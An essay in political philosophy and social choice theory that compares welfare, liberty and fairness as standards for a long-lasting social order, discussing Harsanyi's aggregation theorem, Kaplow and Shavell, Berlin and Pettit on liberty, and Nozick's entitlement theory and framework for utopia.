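# Prosociality, Liberty and Fairness as Aims for a Long-Run Social Order

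## Three aims for a lasting social order

Philosophers and economists judge social arrangements by standards such as prosocial outcomes, liberty and fairness. How to rank or combine these standards is a question for political philosophy and partly for social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to derive a ranking for a whole society from individuals' preferences or welfare. The question is harder when the arrangement is supposed to last, because people who come to dislike it may be unable to change it.

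A coordinated social order consists of shared rules, expectations and enforcement that let many people with different goals act together. In road traffic, for example, drivers bound for different places keep to the same side of the road, each expects the others to do so, and the police fine those who don't. The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasized expectations. He defined a society as having order when someone who knows one part of it can form correct expectations about the rest (quoted in Barry, 1982, *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*). He hoped that people in such a society could each use their own knowledge for their own purposes, within general rules of just conduct (Econlib, *F.A. Hayek*).

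A social order needs more than predictability, though, because a blood feud can be predictable. People also need to cooperate, which often means giving something up for a joint gain. Jon Elster argues in *The Cement of Society* (1989) that social norms coordinate expectations but may or may not help people to cooperate. That is one reason to count enforcement as part of a social order, and most of the problems about liberty arise from enforcement.

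### Prosocial outcomes

A prosocial outcome benefits people other than the one who acts, or people in general. Psychologists mostly study prosocial behaviour, and they have not agreed on how to define it. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, reviewed 273 articles on the subject from four psychology journals and found that only 70 defined the relevant term. Some researchers define prosocial behaviour by the actor's intention and others by its consequences. Praying in private for a sick friend is prosocial if judged by intention, but probably not if judged by consequences. Flattering the boss to win a promotion is prosocial under both definitions, although the motive is selfish.

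A few psychologists define prosocial behaviour as whatever the actor's society values. Pfattheicher and colleagues point out that this definition could include militant attacks on another group. The definition is also a poor standard for judging a social order, since any order its members approved of would pass. Here "prosocial outcome" refers to consequences, and "prosocial behaviour" to behaviour that aims at them.

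Saying that an outcome benefits people requires some idea of *welfare*, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. Richardson, Schokkaert and colleagues compare three accounts of welfare in *Social Progress... A Compass*: happiness, the satisfaction of preferences, and what a person is able to do and be. Economists often represent welfare as a number without specifying which account they mean.

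The least demanding test of a good result is the *Pareto principle*. In its weak form, if everyone prefers one arrangement to another, society should rank it higher. The strong form requires only that some people gain and none lose. Suppose two people have welfare 5 and 5, and a reform would give them 9 and 5. The reform is better under the strong form but not under the weak form, because the second person is indifferent. If the reform would give them 9 and 4, neither form ranks the two arrangements. Ranking them requires a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. *Welfarism* is the view that such a rule should depend only on the welfare that each arrangement gives people.

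### Liberty

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) distinguishes *negative liberty*, which concerns how far other people interfere with a person, from *positive liberty*, which concerns who or what governs that person. People often confuse the two when they talk about freedom.

Only human beings can take negative liberty away, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air does not make a man unfree. Poverty is a harder case. Berlin allows that a poor man may call himself unfree if he believes that other people's arrangements keep him poor, so a dispute about liberty can turn out to be a dispute about economics. One person's negative liberty can also destroy another's ("freedom for the pike is death for the minnows"), so even its keenest defenders accept some law. Berlin wanted people to admit when they lose freedom. Someone who gives it up for the sake of equality may well be right to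 do so, but has less of it afterwards, and calling the result a different kind of freedom only confuses matters.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates positive liberty with a driver crossing an empty town. Nobody forces or blocks any turn, so the driver has full negative liberty. But the driver is addicted to tobacco and is heading for the tobacconist's, even though this means missing an important train. On a positive conception, the driver is unfree because they are acting on a craving they want to be rid of. Communities can also have positive liberty, when they govern themselves.

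Berlin worried that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want could use the idea of positive liberty to coerce them and tell them that they are free. The philosopher John Christman has tried to remove this excuse. On his account, positive liberty depends on whether people came by their desires through reflection or manipulation, regardless of what those desires are. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin saw no possibility of reconciling the two views.

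The republican sense of liberty, named after the Roman republic, starts from a criticism of negative liberty. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit imagines a person who finds every door open, but with a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. The person gets through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls freedom from such power *non-domination*, and holds that someone can lose it without ever being interfered with.

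Pettit (2026) gives his most recent definitions in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a September 2026 seminar. The paper lists four ways to interfere with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking about politics dominates the worker in that choice, even if the employer lets everyone say what they like at election time. Pettit treats domination as clearly objectionable when it affects the *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for a good life in a given society and that everyone could enjoy at once.

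A person can have non-interference without non-domination, or the reverse. A slave with a kindly master suffers little interference but is completely dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* also describes the opposite case of a community where known and non-arbitrary rules regulate life down to the smallest detail. Its members have hardly any choices, even though they have no master.

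Some critics think that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for secure non-interference. Republicans answer that a slave whose master is reliably kind is secure from interference but still has a master. They have more difficulty saying when power is arbitrary. Some say it is arbitrary unless effective, publicly known rules control it. Others say it is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it. A tax collector bound by strict rules that taxpayers had no part in making would pass the first test but fail the second.

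### Fairness and equal standing

Fairness is impartial treatment, both in how people share benefits and burdens and in how they make decisions. Fair shares and fair procedures need not go together. If two equally sick patients need the only dose of a medicine, a coin toss is a fair procedure with a very unequal result. An official who divides a harvest equally without listening to any of the farmers may share it fairly but still treat them badly.

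Richardson and colleagues want a judgement of social progress to cover both outcomes and procedures, because they think no available account of good outcomes captures how well a society's procedures work. They also accept moral limits on the pursuit of good outcomes. For example, lower infant mortality is better than higher, but that doesn't generally permit anyone to steal from a rich uncle to pay for medicines. They set out several rival standards for distribution, including equal opportunity, equality, extra weight for the worse off, and *maximin*, which makes the worst-off position as good as possible. A refinement called *leximin* handles ties by comparing the welfare of the worst-off person in each arrangement, then that of the next worst-off if those are equal, and so on.

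Someone could receive a fair share and still lack *equal standing*, the condition in which people recognise one another as equals who can make claims and are owed reasons. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2007), the philosopher Stephen Darwall gives the example of a man standing on your foot. You might get him to see, perhaps just by grimacing, that you are in pain and that pain is bad, which gives anyone who could relieve it a reason to do so. Or you might demand that he get off because he has no right to stand on your foot. He can accept your demand as a reason to move only if he also accepts your authority to make it, and to complain if he ignores it.

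Darwall then imagines someone who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats this as a supremely important rule, but denies that anyone is entitled to demand it. On Darwall's account, this person still does not respect others as persons. This matters for social orders because a ruler could likewise treat everyone well while answering to no one.

Much of this comes from Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). Kant says that anything with a value can be replaced by an equivalent, while anything with *dignity* has no equivalent. He gives dignity to morality, and to humanity so far as it is capable of morality. From this he develops the idea of a "kingdom of ends", a union of rational beings under common laws that each member helps to make and must also obey. He adds that it is "certainly only an ideal".

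Republicans tie equal standing closely to power. By Pettit's test, people have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Niko Kolodny, the critic Pettit is answering, thinks a person can also be made inferior in ways other than domination, such as by having less influence than their fellows over third parties or by getting less respect for no good reason. But Kolodny also holds that the people involved must be aware of the inferiority, whereas Pettit thinks a person can be dominated and never find out.

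### Uniformity and hegemony

*Uniformity* is an order in which everyone lives by one set of values or one way of life. *Hegemony* is an order in which one person, group or system can impose its will on all others. They often occur together, as when a king enforces a state religion, and people easily mistake an objection to one for an objection to the other.

A hegemon may permit a great deal of variety. Berlin granted that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave subjects a large measure of personal freedom, perhaps more than a democracy would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the political example of an empire that governs a colony by benign neglect. The colonists can live in as many ways as they please, and their own government may well interfere with them more after independence, but until then they are still under hegemony. Joseph Priestley argued in 1769 that a power that could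 compel the American colonists to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

John Stuart Mill feared that custom and people's constant tendency to conform would crush whatever was rich and diverse in a society. Neighbours can do that to one another without a ruler's orders. It is less clear whether this reduces their negative liberty. Berlin defines coercion as deliberate interference, and much social pressure isn't deliberate. But elsewhere in the lecture he says that people oppress someone when they play a part in frustrating that person's wishes, "with or without the intention of doing so", and he lists the "mass hypnosis of custom" among the things liberals protest against.

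People can share laws without sharing a way of life. The members of Kant's kingdom of ends share laws but keep their own private ends, just as drivers who obey the same traffic code can have different destinations.

### North and South

A constructed example illustrates the conflict between the aims. Two communities of equal size, North and South, must choose among three arrangements. Under a *single plan*, one authority directs both communities' work and resources and sends most of them to North, where they produce more. Under *separate rule*, each community runs its own affairs and neither can compel the other. Under a *compulsory sharing pact*, the communities keep their own governments, but North must hand over part of what it produces, and officials collect it by force if necessary. The numbers represent the welfare of a typical member.

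| Arrangement | North | South | Total | Lower of the two | Compulsion across the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single plan | 14 | 2 | 16 | 2 | Yes |
| Separate rule | 9 | 3 | 12 | 3 | No |
| Compulsory sharing pact | 8 | 6 | 14 | 6 | Yes |

North likes the plan best, then separate rule, then the pact. South has the reverse order. Any move from one arrangement to another therefore makes one community worse off, so the Pareto principle ranks none of them above any other.

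Someone who wants the highest total chooses the plan, which totals 16. Someone who wants the worse-off community to do as well as possible chooses the pact, where South gets 6. Someone who objects to compulsion chooses separate rule. The first two choices require comparing North's welfare with South's, but applying the Pareto principle does not.

Separate rule is neither community's worst outcome, but no weighting of the two communities' welfare gives it the highest total. The plan has the highest total if a unit of welfare in South counts for less than one and a half times a unit in North, and the pact does if it counts for more. So a person who picks separate rule needs a reason other than a weighted sum of welfare, and the obvious one is the absence of compulsion.

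The table also omits questions that a republican or a Kantian would immediately ask: who draws up the plan, whether South can remove the planners, and whether South and North wrote the pact together as equals. If North, under separate rule, keeps an army that could cross the border at will but never does, South has negative liberty, but North still dominates it. Separate rule removes compulsion only between the communities. A local majority or despot might still use a good deal of compulsion within either one.

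### Where the views part

In *What do we want in a good society?* (2025), the sociologist Lane Kenworthy lists 24 aims and remarks that 100 people asked to rank them might well give 100 different orderings. He also asks how far the aims trade off against each other, or how close a society can get to "all of the above".

North and South disagree about which aim should give way, and about whether they could avoid ranking the aims at all by bargaining or by agreeing on rules that each accepts for its own reasons. Social choice theorists ask whether any method of choosing can always respect unanimity, liberty and equality together. Other questions are whether North and South should come to live alike, and whether one power should govern both. Experiments offer evidence on what people choose when they have to give up some of one aim to get more of another. The last question is how much to settle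 now, since Richardson and colleagues warn that, in general, some social changes can't be undone.

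## The case for putting everyone's welfare first

A welfarist can care deeply about liberty and fairness. Compulsion usually frustrates people and often makes them poorer, since officials seldom know a person's circumstances as well as that person does. Unfair treatment makes people resentful and less willing to cooperate. A welfarist counts these harms because they make lives go worse, but denies that liberty or fairness matters apart from its effects on how well people's lives go. Anyone who disagrees has to say for whose sake a society should give up welfare for more liberty or fairness if nobody's life goes better as a result.

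For a long time, the weak point of this position was its case for adding up people's welfare. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects. But as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Bentham gave no reason for summing rather than, for example, giving extra weight to the worse off. The economist John Harsanyi supplied a reason in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

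### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Expected utility theory* gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. A person's preferences between gambles determine these utilities. Suppose someone likes bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). If they are indifferent between a certain strawberry and a gamble with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut, a strawberry has utility 0.8 for them.

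Harsanyi's premises, in the version that Greaves states, are these:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys it too.
3. The overall ranking also obeys the strong Pareto principle, and it treats two prospects as equally good if they are equally good for everyone.

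Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, *W* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ, with a positive weight for each person.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs hardly any mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the overall value be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. For illustration, let an apple have utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry have utility 0.8 for Bob. The problem is to find the overall value, *x*, of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

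A coin toss could decide what Ann and Bob get in two ways. In the "together" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the "apart" toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither toss is better for anyone, so by the Pareto premise they are equally good overall.

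The together toss is worth half of *x*. In each outcome of the apart toss, one person has a coconut and only the other has anything better, so overall value is proportional to the other person's utility. If *w* is the overall value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* is the value of the reverse, then the two outcomes are worth 0.6*w* and 0.8*v*, and the toss is worth half their sum. Equating the two tosses gives *x* = 0.6*w* + 0.8*v*, a weighted sum. If *w* and *v* are both 0.5, *x* is 0.7.

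The controversial step is treating the two tosses as equally good. An egalitarian may prefer the together toss, because the apart toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other does better. Greaves mentions this as a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects. The welfarist can answer that neither Ann nor Bob has a reason of their own to prefer the together toss. If the apart toss gave each of them a small extra chance of a banana, it would be a better prospect for both, but the egalitarian might still prefer the together toss.

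Unanimity can also rest on mistakes. Two sides might both favour a war because each expects to win. Some critics therefore defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this difficulty only by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The result does not require perfect compliance with the Pareto principle. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule that violates the principle only slightly must be close to a weighted sum.

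### Equal weights and comparable lives

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If *w* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.1, Ann counts nine times as much as Bob, and every premise still holds. Requiring equal weights doesn't solve this, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so we could double all of Ann's numbers and halve her weight without changing anything.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Everyone's utility must then depend on welfare in the same way, so the weights are no longer needed. But the principle makes sense only if one person's welfare can be higher or lower than another's, and many economists refuse to make such comparisons. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using the smallest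 increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a unit. One awkward consequence, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, is that a more sensitive person gains more welfare than others from the same rise in income.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to derive comparisons between people's utilities from preferences alone. They call two people's utilities comparable when a common yardstick adds the same amount to both. For example, if an extra sack of grain adds one unit to everyone's utility, however much of anything they already have, then a difference of three units is worth three sacks to everyone. Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner who relies only on such comparisons, and otherwise accepts the economist Kenneth Arrow's standard conditions on social choice, must add utilities up. But a society's preferences may fit several yardsticks. One of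 them leads to Harsanyi's sum and another to multiplying utilities together, which favours more equal outcomes. The proof therefore narrows the disagreement, but choosing between yardsticks still takes a further economic or moral judgement.

Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which is that Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles and need not be proportional to welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, two people with welfare 5 each have more total utility (4.5) than two people with 10 and 0 (3.2), although total welfare is the same. Ranking outcomes by total utility then gives more weight to welfare gains for people who are worse off. This view, called *prioritarianism*, satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises.

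For North and South, the single plan has the highest total welfare, but the compulsory sharing pact scores higher with square roots, 5.28 to 5.16. Separate rule comes last on both measures.

On Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's reading, Harsanyi did establish a link between inequality and risk. An observer with an even chance of living in either community would face an even chance of 14 or 2 under the plan, and of 8 or 6 under the pact. The observer should accept the plan's inequality if, and only if, they think its gamble is worth taking. John Rawls thought that people in such a position should look only at the worst outcome, which means giving up expected utility theory. Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that "well-being" had no settled numerical meaning before decision theory, so he was free to give it one. If so, much of the dispute is about words, although North and South would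 still have to choose between the plan and the pact.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns how to combine people's welfare. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, argue that nothing except welfare should count at all. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose a rule gives weight to something besides welfare. Then it ranks some arrangement *x* above another, *y*, although everyone's welfare is the same in both.
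2. Improve *y* by giving everyone a little more of some good that they all want.
3. Assume that the rule is continuous, so that a tiny change in the amount of this good changes its assessment only slightly. If the addition is small enough, the rule still ranks *x* above the improved *y*.
4. But everyone prefers the improved *y* to *x*. The rule therefore violates even the weak Pareto principle.

Someone who gives a principle of fairness weight of its own, apart from its effects on welfare, can prefer a policy that everyone affected likes less. One such principle is that the punishment should fit the crime. Suppose that everyone in a town sometimes drops litter. The town can catch every offender and charge them the cost of clearing up, or catch one in ten and charge ten times as much. The heavy fines worry people, but they let the town employ fewer wardens and collect less tax. Suppose these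 effects cancel out exactly for every resident. Someone who gives the principle weight of its own then prefers the proportionate fines. If the heavy fines also came with an extra loaf of bread a year for every resident, all the residents would prefer them, but someone who thinks the principle matters more than a loaf would still choose the proportionate fines.

Kaplow and Shavell apply the theorem to rewards for merit and to many other ideas of fairness. The theorem doesn't establish how often such cases arise, and exact ties in everyone's welfare must be rare. When interests conflict, a non-welfarist need not override a unanimous preference. For example, a person who chooses separate rule for North and South because it avoids compulsion goes against one community's preference but not both. The theorem also doesn't determine which welfarist rule is best, since adding up welfare and adding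 up its square roots both respect unanimous preferences.

Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected in 2003 that Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not establish welfarism as social choice theorists usually define it. On that definition, a welfarist must use the same formula for every society, but the proof considers one society at a time. A rule could maximise total welfare in societies that grew rich by honest work and use leximin in those that grew rich by conquest. Within each society the rule would depend only on welfare, even though a judgement about fairness determined which formula applied. In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) accept the point but call it irrelevant to their purpose. People who want the punishment to fit the crime want it to fit in their own society, and varying the formula between societies does not achieve that. Kaplow and Shavell are surely right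 about the principles people actually hold.

### Fairness as a right that people can waive

Chang's own, more fundamental objection, in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), is that rules can give weight to fairness without ever violating the Pareto principle. Such rules treat the fairest available arrangement as something everyone has a right to, but which they can all agree to give up. That arrangement ranks above any alternative unless everyone prefers the alternative, in which case they waive the right. The residents of the littering town would waive their right to proportionate fines and take the bread.

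Such a rule is discontinuous. When welfare is exactly tied, the proportionate fines rank higher, but the heavy fines rank higher if they make each resident even slightly better off. Kaplow and Shavell object that the smallest saving in administrative costs can then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone agrees to it.

The rule also makes the ranking of two arrangements depend on whether a third is available, because what people will waive depends on what they could otherwise insist on. Kaplow and Shavell call this absurd. They imagine a society where Bill, the richest person, can veto a change that would rescue everyone else from the brink of starvation. Chang answers that only an unreasonable idea of fairness would give Bill that veto.

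Chang seems to be right about the logic. Even a rule that compares total welfare and uses fairness only to break ties respects the Pareto principle without being welfarist, so the principle alone cannot prove welfarism. The remaining question is whether continuity is a reasonable demand. If fairness is a feature of the world that makes it better, it would be strange for its value to vanish when the last objector agrees. This wouldn't be strange if fairness is something people owe one another, because people can waive what they are owed, as when a creditor forgives a debt or Darwall's man decides not to complain about someone standing on his foot.

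### Tossing a coin, and the separateness of persons

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) attacked Harsanyi's assumption that the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. Suppose two people have equal claims to an indivisible good that would raise either person's welfare from 1 to 3. Giving it to the first person produces a total of 4, and so does tossing a coin, so the two policies are equally good by Harsanyi's formula. But only the coin toss gives the second person a chance, and many people think that makes it better.

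A welfarist may reply that being denied a chance hurts the loser, and that the sum of welfare should include this hurt. That reply doesn't work if the loser never finds out. A stronger reply is that once the first person has won the toss, the situation looks the same as if they had been chosen without one, so anyone who values fair chances should toss again. Diamond's defenders can answer that the second person has already had a fair chance, but this makes the history of a decision matter as well as its outcome, which Harsanyi's premise rules out.

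The coin toss is more of a problem for adding up utilities than for welfarism itself. A rule that multiplies the two people's expected welfare gives 3 × 1 = 3 for handing over the good and 2 × 2 = 4 for the toss, so it favours the toss on the basis of expected welfare alone.

Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians do not take the separateness of persons seriously. A person can sensibly endure a painful hour at the dentist for years without toothache, because the same person gets both. Under the single plan, however, South has the pain and North has the comfort. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that his theorem starts from what is good for each person separately and has the sum as its conclusion. They can add that every society trades some people's losses against other people's gains, as when it builds a road through somebody's fields. But Harsanyi also assumes that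 society should choose between risks as one rational person would, which a follower of Rawls has reason to reject. Someone who shares Rawls's worry could also remain a welfarist and give priority to the worse off.

### Which preferences count

People who live under oppression may learn to want little. If South's people believed they deserved only a score of 2, they might say they were content with the plan, and a planner who measured welfare by contentment would record a much higher score. A slave who has grown fond of a kind master might also say he is content. Sen and others conclude that happiness and satisfied preferences are poor measures of how well such lives go.

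A welfarist can switch to another measure of welfare, such as what people are able to do and be. This seriously weakens any case that relies on Kaplow and Shavell, who count that view as non-welfarist. The idea that nobody should overrule what everyone wants is what makes their argument persuasive. But if an expert's list of capabilities defines welfare, an arrangement can be better for everyone even though nobody wants it.

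Preferences about other people's lives also cause trouble. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, studies a society that defers to each person on matters affecting only that person. Under expected utility theory, and if people's concern for themselves is separable from their concern for others, such a society must maximise a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities. What people want for one another can affect only the weights. Such a society must give up the Pareto principle. Suppose two neighbours each gain 1 from drinking and lose 2 from the other's drinking. Both would prefer that neither drank, but Mori's society lets both drink. Sen's better-known theorem about liberty and unanimity describes a similar conflict. Mori also reports a result by Eden and Piacquadio that, under their assumptions, a rule that keeps the Pareto principle depends almost entirely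 on what people want for others. So a welfarist who counts every preference may give little weight to people's wishes about their own lives.

Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, argues that no one can base policy recommendations on people's preferences alone, because recommending something means ranking one's own principles above contrary preferences. If everyone in a society wanted goods distributed by merit, a welfarist adviser could hardly follow their wishes and still recommend welfarism. The argument applies only to people who equate welfare with satisfied preferences, so an adviser who cares about happiness instead can avoid it.

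### When different people exist

Kaplow and Shavell's argument uses complete unanimity, and Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population. Over centuries, though, different social orders would lead to different people being born. A natural, slight extension of the Pareto principle counts an arrangement as better if all but one of the people concerned prefer it and the remaining person doesn't prefer the other. In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) proves that when the remaining person may not exist, even this extension produces a cycle, in which each arrangement is better than the next and the last is better than the first. The following table applies his construction to three possible people. A dash means that the person never exists.

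| Arrangement | Ann | Bob | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Arrangement 1 is better than 2 for Ann and Bob, and Cara has no preference between them, because she doesn't exist in 2. Arrangement 2 is better than 3 for Ann and Bob, 3 is better than 4 for Ann and Cara, and so on down the table. But 6 is better than 1 for Bob and Cara, so every arrangement is worse than some other and none is best.

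The ordinary Pareto principle for a fixed population still holds, as do the theorems of Harsanyi and of Kaplow and Shavell. But Sakamoto shows that similar cycles can arise with a fixed population if people cannot compare some of their options, such as becoming a scholar and becoming an artist.

One response is to set a level of welfare at which a life becomes worth adding. If the level is low, a vast population living just above it can rank higher than a smaller one whose members flourish. If it is high, a large and happy population slightly below it ranks lower than a single person exactly at it. The alternative is to apply the Pareto principle only when the same people exist either way, but then it doesn't apply to most choices between social orders that are meant to last.

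## The case for putting liberty first

If the single plan replaced separate rule, North's welfare would rise from 9 to 14 and South's would fall from 3 to 2. Total welfare would rise by 4, but the philosopher Robert Nozick would object, as Rawls did, that the gain and the loss fall on different people. In Nozick's view, there are only separate people with one life each, and the planners would be using some of them to benefit others.

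Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) also applies this objection to redistribution. In Nozick's view, the compulsory sharing pact would use North for South's benefit, and it doesn't matter that South gains three units while North loses only one.

### Rights as side constraints

Nozick treats rights as *side constraints*, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the goal. Someone who values rights could instead try to minimize the total number of violations. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning their homes, and officials could calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. Anyone who wants the fewest violations should approve, because one violation would prevent many, but if rights are side constraints, the officials may not punish him.

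This can look irrational, because if violations are so bad, it seems better to prevent as many as possible. Nozick answers with Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. That principle forbids an official to treat someone as a mere means, even to reduce the number of people treated that way. Nozick mostly avoids the question of whether a constraint may give way to avert a catastrophe. He also describes his argument from people's separateness to a ban on aggression as only a promising sketch. A critic could accept that people are separate and still think some taxation is compatible with that.

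Nozick holds that a society may choose only among the options that remain once people have exercised their rights. This is also his answer to Sen's theorem about liberty and unanimity. The state may protect everyone against violence, theft and fraud, and may enforce contracts. Nozick calls this the *minimal state* and holds that any state that does more violates people's rights. He still held the core of this view in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* quotes him writing that year that all a society should coercively demand is "adherence to the ethics of respect", by which he meant a set of rights against interference.

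### The Wilt Chamberlain argument

Most theories of fair shares are *patterned*, meaning that they require people's holdings to be equal, or to vary with something such as need or merit. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* instead proposes a historical theory, in which people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, and to what they received by voluntary exchange or gift from someone entitled to it. A further principle covers the repair of past injustices. If everyone is entitled to what they hold, the distribution is just, however unequal it is.

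Nozick's best-known argument against patterns is about a basketball star, Wilt Chamberlain:

1. Start from whatever distribution you think is just, perhaps equal shares. Call it D1.
2. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games.
3. Over the season a million people come to watch, and each drops a quarter into a box with his name on it. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Call this distribution D2.
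4. Under D1 the fans were entitled to their quarters, and they chose to give them to Chamberlain. Everyone who stayed at home still has what they had before. So D2 seems to be just too.
5. But D2 no longer fits the pattern. To restore it, the state must either stop the fans from paying or take the money away afterwards, and it must keep doing so for as long as people go on trading and giving.

Abolishing private industry wouldn't avoid the problem, because Chamberlain could play after hours, and somebody else might melt down a few possessions, build a machine and pay others to work it. Nozick writes that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". He concedes that some very weak patterns might survive free exchange, but he thinks no pattern with an egalitarian component would.

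The state could interfere without policing the stadium, by taking $100,000 from Chamberlain at the end of the year and returning ten cents to each fan. Nozick still objects, because he thinks that taking the earnings of several hours' work is like taking the hours, and that it gives other people a kind of part-ownership of the worker.

A defender of patterns can object earlier, at step 4. As Sanchez (2011) explains, a just distribution need not give people an unlimited right to the particular assets they hold under it. They might instead have a right to a share of what society produces over time, so that each newborn child has a claim on everyone else. If so, the fans' quarters were always subject to tax, and no distribution at a single moment could have satisfied the pattern.

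### Cohen on third parties

G. A. Cohen's *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) disputes the claim that the people who stayed at home have lost nothing. What someone can do with their money depends on how much others have. A woman who never watches basketball has the same savings after the season as before it, but if she wants a house she may now have to bid against a man with a quarter of a million dollars. Cohen adds that people not yet born may have an interest in stopping the contract, since they never had a share under D1 and will grow up among any inequalities the transfers produce.

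Nozick's main argument against this is that people constantly narrow one another's options without wronging anyone. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable woman and man marry each other, then the next two, and so on down to the last pair, who can only marry each other or stay single. Everyone else's choices have left them with very little choice of their own, yet they have no complaint against the other couples. He would say the same of the woman looking for a house.

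The marriage example shows that losing options is not always an injustice. But the freedom to choose a spouse protects something far more personal than $250,000, and Cohen and Nozick disagree about whether property rights are equally strong. Nozick also accepts some limits on property for the sake of third parties. He concedes that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water, and the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2005) uses this concession against him. So he and Cohen differ over how badly a purchase must affect other people before those people have a claim.

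Cohen worries more about power. He argues that a long history of market transactions leaves most people with no choice but to work for some person or group. Nozick replies that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided that everyone else acted within their rights. By the same reasoning, a justly imprisoned murderer stays in prison voluntarily. On Nozick's definition, whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what rights people have, so the voluntariness of a market cannot be evidence for those rights.

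The Chamberlain argument therefore proves that no society can keep an egalitarian pattern for generations and also let people give and trade without limit. Choosing unlimited giving and trading over the pattern requires a further argument for strong property rights, and Nozick's case for those rights rests on his sketch of the idea that people lead separate lives.

### A framework for utopia

Nozick worried that the minimal state might seem uninspiring, but he argues that it is the one thing worth saving from the utopian tradition. He begins by asking readers to imagine that they can create any world they like and fill it with people, but that all of these people can leave and create worlds of their own. Anyone who creates a world where everyone else slaves for them will soon be alone in it. A world lasts only if nobody in it would rather go elsewhere, so worlds have to compete for members,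 much as firms compete for workers.

The nearest thing in real life is a range of communities that people may found, join if the members admit them, and leave when they wish. No community may impose its ideal on another. Nozick doubts that one society could suit people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, or that anybody could design it in advance if it could. It would be better to let people try many communities and abandon those they dislike, an idea close to Mill's "experiments in living". People can also revive an abandoned experiment when conditions change, whereas biological evolution cannot easily bring back a lost mutation.

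The communities need not be libertarian. A commune may require members to share equally for as long as they stay, and it may ban books. Nozick denies a nation the same powers, but his explanation is tentative. Members of a small community may own its land jointly, and they can't avoid meeting people whose conduct offends them, whereas citizens of a nation can mostly ignore one another. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply this to the public streets of a village. It is also unclear how it applies to a community that grows to a million members.

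### The liberal archipelago

Chandran Kukathas relies even more heavily on people's freedom to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he argues that the fundamental principle of a free society is freedom of association. He pictures such a society as a group of islands with competing and overlapping authorities, instead of a hierarchy with a state at the top. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that the sea in this metaphor is liberal because people may form islands and move between them, but an island can have any rules at all.

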